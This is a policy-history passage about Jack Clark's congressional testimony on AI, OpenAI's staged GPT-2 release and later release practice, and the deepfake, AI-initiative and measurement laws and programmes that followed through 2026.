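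Clark answered that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that if none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". He had told Congress much the same. This is a fair defence of the experiment, though by making it he concedes most of what the critics said about GPT-2 itself.

### Clark's view five years later

Clark conceded more after he left for Anthropic. In issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2024) wrote that everything OpenAI had predicted for GPT-2 did happen, but mostly far later and with much better systems. The harm had also been less significant than he expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models so far was mass-producing low-grade content for money, which was not on OpenAI's list.

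Clark blamed part of the error on asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Few organisations have OpenAI's skills, and misuse spread only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology very simple to use. He also thought OpenAI had run too few experiments. The Cornell study of fake news had been helpful, but no experiment supported the claim that people would use GPT-2 to "impersonate others online", one of the three dangers he had described to the Intelligence Committee.

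Clark suspected that the slow release had provoked people to build and publish copies, and that fewer would have appeared if OpenAI had released the model at once. The Brown team's subtitle, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fits this explanation. Grover, another of his examples, fits it less well, because its developers at first held back their own largest models.

His strongest argument was about cost. By his rough estimate, training GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would cost $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a similar model at around $20. At either price, any attempt to keep GPT-2 scarce would have failed within a few years. This argument applies only to a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive, so one developer can still be the only one with a given ability for a while.

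The experience made Clark more suspicious of strict regulation. He had come to oppose licences for developing AI, partly because governments rarely give up powers. Anthropic might well have needed such a licence, so he had a stake in the question. He remained confident about one recommendation from the February 2019 announcement, that governments should measure what AI can do and how it spreads.

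### Release practice since GPT-2

Staged release remained one option among several. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) noted that some experts still recommended it, but also gave an example of how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

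After GPT-2, OpenAI mostly stopped publishing the weights of its language models and sold access to the models instead. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which OpenAI could not do with a downloaded copy of GPT-2. OpenAI has also made its release decisions more formal. OpenAI (2025) reported that a safety committee of its board, formed in May 2024, can delay a major release until the committee is satisfied about safety.

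Competition can still weaken these rules. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune (2025) that nothing OpenAI said about safety was "carved in stone". OpenAI had used similar reasoning in May 2019, when it justified releasing the medium GPT-2 partly by what others could already build. This reasoning is hard to fault in a single case, because withholding something that everyone has protects nobody. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one determines how cautious the others are.

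In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on the same day. They were its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger one to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and computer hacking. With GPT-2, OpenAI had done much of its testing between releases, when it could no longer recall the smaller models it had already published.

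OpenAI now prefers "iterative deployment" for its most capable systems. In its 2026 principles, quoted by index.vn, the company argued that society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability. This approach is gradual, like the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, but each step is now a new and stronger model rather than a larger version of one that OpenAI had already finished.

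## How lawmakers responded

### Hurd's subcommittee, April 2018

Two of the six members at Clark's first hearing quoted the *Malicious Use* report. In her opening remarks, Kelly quoted a sentence about cyber attacks. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, later read Clark almost the same sentence and asked, "So how worried should we be?"

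Clark did not say how worried to be. He thought AI would improve both attacks and defences, and that nobody yet knew which it would improve more. He wanted a government agency to watch for dangerous new abilities so there would be time to "make the appropriate regulations before harm occurs". This was more supportive of regulation than his opening statement, in which he had called existing regulatory tools insufficient and recommended norms.

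Hurd liked the idea of measurement. When Clark admitted that it might not sound exciting, Hurd replied that the subcommittee also dealt with government IT purchasing, "which isn't sexy either". He then asked what a government AI competition would test. Clark proposed a competition for every agency, based on problems the agency already knew about. Contestants might cut bureaucracy, improve health care for veterans or predict environmental decline in places hit by extreme weather. Hurd next asked about choosing a winner, and Clark improvised, suggesting that they time how quickly people get through the system.

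Clark gave a better answer on bias. He said a city that wants speech recognition for its public information line should test the system on the groups least represented in its population, because that will almost always expose faults.

Hurd wondered whether the first rule of ethical AI should be that people can audit how a system reached its decision. Buchanan warned that making systems explainable often reduces their performance. Clark compared AI to disaster responders, who cannot always explain what they did but whom people trust because of their training. He wanted AI systems to make "sensible" decisions and thought the right people could train them to do so.

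A few minutes later Clark gave an example that undermines this. Hurd had asked about "pre-crime", his term for using algorithms to predict who will offend, including when jails decide whom to release. Clark told another story of an OpenAI robot that moved the table, this time when it was supposed to reach for a water bottle. Expert researchers had trained that robot. Clark accepted that prediction might be justified in aircraft security, as Shapiro had argued, but urged great caution elsewhere, because a system could be making "completely bananas decisions" about people's lives without anyone finding out. Buchanan pointed out that courts already used such systems in sentencing, and encouraged Hurd and Clark to find out how widely.

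At the end of the hearing, Hurd, the chair, asked each witness what Congress should do. Clark recommended more discussions like this one, leading to agreement on specific things to measure. He had submitted much more concrete proposals in writing, but he did not mention NIST, the Office of Technology Assessment or funding in his answer.

### The deepfakes hearing

In his opening remarks on 13 June 2019, Schiff imagined a troll farm using "text-generating algorithms" to write false stories at scale, which is very close to the misuse of GPT-2 that OpenAI had feared. But his first questions went to witnesses other than Clark. He asked Citron whether to end the legal immunity that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms for what their users post. He asked Watts how the United States should answer a Russian deepfake of Joe Biden.

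Much of the hearing then dealt with platforms and free speech. Citron thought platforms should have taken down the doctored Pelosi video, and Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, called that view one of the scarier things he had heard all morning.

Clark did not answer a question until the fourth member's turn, when Brad Wenstrup, an Ohio Republican, asked the panel about labelling fakes, checking them before they spread and extraditing the people who make them. Clark said instead that technical progress would keep surprising everyone and that some third party should be measuring it. Wenstrup moved on to Citron without comment. Later Val Demings, a Florida Democrat, asked Watts how intelligence agencies should forecast the technology's effects. Clark added that researchers publish their techniques openly, so it would be easy to compile figures on how fast the techniques improve. Demings thanked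 him and yielded back her time. Clark had also raised measurement in his oral statement, and no member asked him a follow-up question about it.

Members took an interest in Clark's past as a reporter. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked whether deepfakes would deepen distrust of journalists. Clark called this a severe and "potentially undercovered" threat, because people who dislike a story already attack its author and could now do so with faked evidence. He added that checking footage takes time and money, and that fewer and fewer news organisations are doing well financially, so someone would have to pay for the checking.

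Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, found a new fake video of Mark Zuckerberg during the hearing and asked whether Facebook was right to leave it up. Clark thought so in this case, but said the platforms were "groping in the dark" and should develop common policies. Crawford then supposed that the technology would at some point be available off the shelf to people at home. "It already is," Clark replied. Doermann added that a high school student with a good gaming computer could train a deepfake system overnight using free software.

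Clark was less convincing on who should be responsible for fakes. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked whether platforms should have an editor's duty of care. Clark doubted such controls would work, because people quickly set up new platforms to evade them. He preferred verifying users and making them answerable for what they post. When Welch asked who would be liable for a fake that ruined a company's stock market launch, Clark deferred to "the lawyer", Citron, who said the person who made the fake would be liable.

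Welch also asked whether any standard could seem fair to both parties. Clark suggested open technical standards, developed mainly by academics, for judging whether something is fake. Such a standard could establish that a video is synthetic, but a platform would still have to decide whether to remove it, and the parties were arguing about that decision. Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, had complained that platforms mostly banned conservatives.

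Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, asked the question that suited Clark best, which was whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open-source, meaning free for anyone to copy and use. He invited anyone on the panel to answer, and Doermann said yes, but his main example was MediFor, a Pentagon programme he had run to detect manipulated media. Publishing a detection tool is much easier to defend than publishing one that makes fakes. Doermann did argue that adversaries would learn the techniques anyway, and Stewart accepted this "with some hesitation".

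Clark said nothing, although OpenAI was withholding the two largest versions of GPT-2 at the time. Stewart had only ten seconds left when he reached his next question, so there may have been no time.

No member asked about GPT-2. The name does not appear in the transcript from the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, and nobody mentioned it in the discussion at the Science Committee 13 days later. Clark left the name out of his oral statement, which probably made questions about it less likely. Members who had not read his written statement had no way of knowing that his company was running an experiment in how to release this kind of technology.

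Near the end of the hearing, Schiff asked the panel how many of the millions who saw the Pelosi video would ever learn that it was doctored. Clark answered first. He assumed that only a "tiny minority" would, because corrections rarely travel as far as the original story, but he had no figures. The Register, where Clark once worked, took its headline about the hearing from another of his remarks, that AI was an accelerant of the problem and not its cause.

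### The Science Committee, June 2019

Sixteen members asked questions on 26 June, and Clark answered eleven of them. Suzanne Bonamici, Mikie Sherrill, Conor Lamb and Kendra Horn spent most of their time on bias or on AI at work, and two other members asked about diversity in the workforce. Bias and AI at work also took up time elsewhere in the hearing, because Whittaker and Buolamwini brought them into their answers to other questions. Clark had spent much of his oral statement on bias, but Horn directed her questions about biased systems to other witnesses. Lamb did the same with his questions about employers monitoring workers.

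Members more often asked Clark about safety and competition with other countries. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked what would happen if another country came to dominate AI. Clark answered that developers build values into AI systems, so the dominant country's values would partly govern everyone else. Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, asked the same about China and technical standards, and Clark agreed that the United States should lead. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, asked how to motivate developers to make products safe. Clark suggested contests for the least biased system, while Whittaker said that companies should be liable for the harm they cause, which would work even on companies with no interest in winning a contest.

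Sherrill asked how AI would affect jobs. "We do not have the data," Clark said, and he recommended a proper study, starting with the effects of software that already analyses images. In 2018 he had similarly told Kelly that he could not predict how many jobs a region would lose to a new industrial robot.

At least one member had evidently looked at Clark's written statement. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, repeated its comparison between the growth in computing and Moore's law, which Clark had not made aloud. Beyer also counted 24 recommendations from the panel and singled out one of Clark's, to test AI for socially harmful failures. He then asked what to do about AI that might one day run everything. Clark recommended building the institutions now and compared the missing system to weather forecasting.

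Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was more alarmed. He compared humanity to the Neanderthals and asked what share of AI research went into preventing self-awareness and ambition. Clark gave no figure but described OpenAI's safety team and its work on systems that learn human values. Sherman replied, "I don't want to be replaced by a really nice new form of intelligence." His objection was reasonable, since he wanted a tool with no goals of its own and teaching a powerful system good values is a way to give it better goals.

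Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, gave the clearest endorsement of a Clark proposal, saying that having NIST create standards "sounds a good idea". Members also sent questions afterwards. Clark's written answers fill five pages of the record printed by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, compared with seven for Buolamwini and three each for Whittaker and Tourassi.

### The white paper

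Hurd had promised a summary of his three hearings. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) covered four challenges: jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. The paper came out on 25 September, according to *Members of Congress look to make AI a priority* (Federal Times, 2018).

Hurd and Kelly's chief recommendation was more federal spending on research, which Clark and several other witnesses had supported. The recommendations in the executive summary do not include measurement, Clark's main theme, though Hurd and Kelly wanted the government to increase its capacity to understand AI and manage its risks. The passages on American leadership and on jobs cite Buchanan and Shapiro from the April panel but not Clark. The most striking job figures did not come from that panel, since Kelly had quoted them before any of the witnesses spoke.

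Clark's work probably had more effect on the part about malicious use, since Kelly had already quoted his report on that subject. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Hurd and Kelly warned in the paper of cyber attacks that exploit weaknesses in computer networks. They also recommended that the government consider how AI "could be used to harm individuals and society" and prepare for it. This is similar to Clark's advice that researchers should think like attackers, although Hurd and Kelly addressed theirs to government.

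The white paper led to further work in Congress. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *1 Pager on National AI Strategy Resolution* (2020) announced that Hurd and Kelly would introduce a resolution outlining a national AI strategy, and the House adopted one that December. The center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* said its effort was designed partly to advance the 2018 white paper. These documents link Hurd's hearings to the House resolution, but Clark was one of many witnesses at those hearings.

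### The laws that followed

Congress passed four laws that overlap with what the witnesses had discussed.

| Law | Enacted | Relevant provisions | Closest match at the hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Authorization Act for 2020 | 20 December 2019 | An intelligence report on foreign deepfakes, and prizes of up to $5 million for detection tools | Watts on intelligence, Clark on competitions |
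| Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act | 23 December 2020 | Research on fake media through the National Science Foundation, and on ways to measure it through NIST | Gonzalez's question, Clark's written statement of 13 June |
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | 1 January 2021 | Coordination of federal AI research, a voluntary NIST framework for managing AI risks, and a study of AI and jobs | Clark on NIST and on jobs |
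| Take It Down Act | 19 May 2025 | A ban on publishing intimate images of people without consent, including AI fakes, and a duty on platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Citron |

The deepfake provisions of the defence act became law six months after the Intelligence Committee's hearing. The hearing may well have contributed to them, since they are in the part of the act that covers the intelligence agencies, which the committee oversees. Watts had asked for intelligence on adversaries able to use deepfakes, and the report required by the act is closer to his request than to anything Clark said. The act's prizes match Clark's written request for competitions, but the Pentagon had been running technology contests for years.

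The 2020 act on generative adversarial networks, which train a generator of fakes to fool a detector, is the law most clearly linked to a hearing. On 26 June 2019, Gonzalez asked how the National Science Foundation and other agencies could make sure the country had tools to detect deepfakes. He introduced the House version of the bill that September, but Congress passed the Senate version.

Gonzalez already had the main idea when he asked his question. Clark answered that government should read the research literature, where it could have seen deepfakes coming two years earlier, while Whittaker and Tourassi called for research money. Clark had asked the Intelligence Committee in writing for research funding and common ways to measure fakes, and Congress enacted something very similar. The similarity alone doesn't show that Gonzalez or the senators took the idea from him.

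Clark's requests overlap most with the National AI Initiative Act, which Johnson and Frank Lucas, the Science Committee's senior Republican, introduced in March 2020. But NIST's role was already growing before the bill. Lucas noted in his statement for the June 2019 hearing that President Trump's AI initiative had directed NIST to plan technical standards, and that NIST intended to expand its measurement research. Clark had suggested NIST earlier, in April 2018, but the agency was the obvious candidate because measurement is its job. His support may have helped the idea along, but it could have come up without him.

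Clark had also told Sherrill that Congress needed a study of AI's effect on jobs. In the act, Congress commissioned one from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and they published it in November 2024. By then Kelly, Sherrill and many others had spent years asking what AI would do to employment, so Congress could easily have had the idea without Clark.

The act put no duties on AI developers, and the risk framework NIST published in January 2023 is voluntary. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, Lucas (2023) credited his committee with a "measured approach" dating from the act and warned against rushing to regulate. This view was compatible with Clark's preference for norms and voluntary tests, but Republicans on the committee had many reasons of their own for holding it.

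The Take It Down Act is the law that Clark influenced least. Citron had told the Intelligence Committee that she was helping to draft a narrow law against harmful impersonations, and had described the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose enemies spread a fake pornographic video of her. Clark said that users should be held responsible for what they post, which fits the criminal part of the act. However, he was sceptical of controlling speech through platforms, and the act requires them to remove material like the Ayyub video. Congress passed it almost six years after the hearing, and its sponsors pointed to more recent victims, including a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her.

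### Federal measurement by late 2026

Clark wanted the government to track how people use AI and what it can do. The government tracks some of each, mostly under programmes that began years after he testified.

A Census Bureau survey comes closest to a regular forecast of AI use. Since September 2023 it has asked businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and the share that do rose from under 4% to about 9% by mid-2025. Federal agencies also publish lists of their AI systems, a requirement that Trump first ordered in December 2020 and Congress wrote into law in 2022. The lists for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses. They are a large improvement on the press releases and leaks that Clark complained about in 2019. Whittaker also asked for more disclosure at that hearing, so Clark deserves no special credit for the change.

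A centre inside NIST is responsible for testing the AI systems themselves. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave more weight to national security and foreign competition. That September the centre published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, the kind of test Clark had recommended to the select committee three months earlier.

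Congress has still not required developers to submit their models for federal testing, so the centre depends largely on their cooperation. Congress has also not revived the Office of Technology Assessment. In January 2019, five months before Clark's last two appearances for OpenAI, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, created a science and technology team that does some of the same work.
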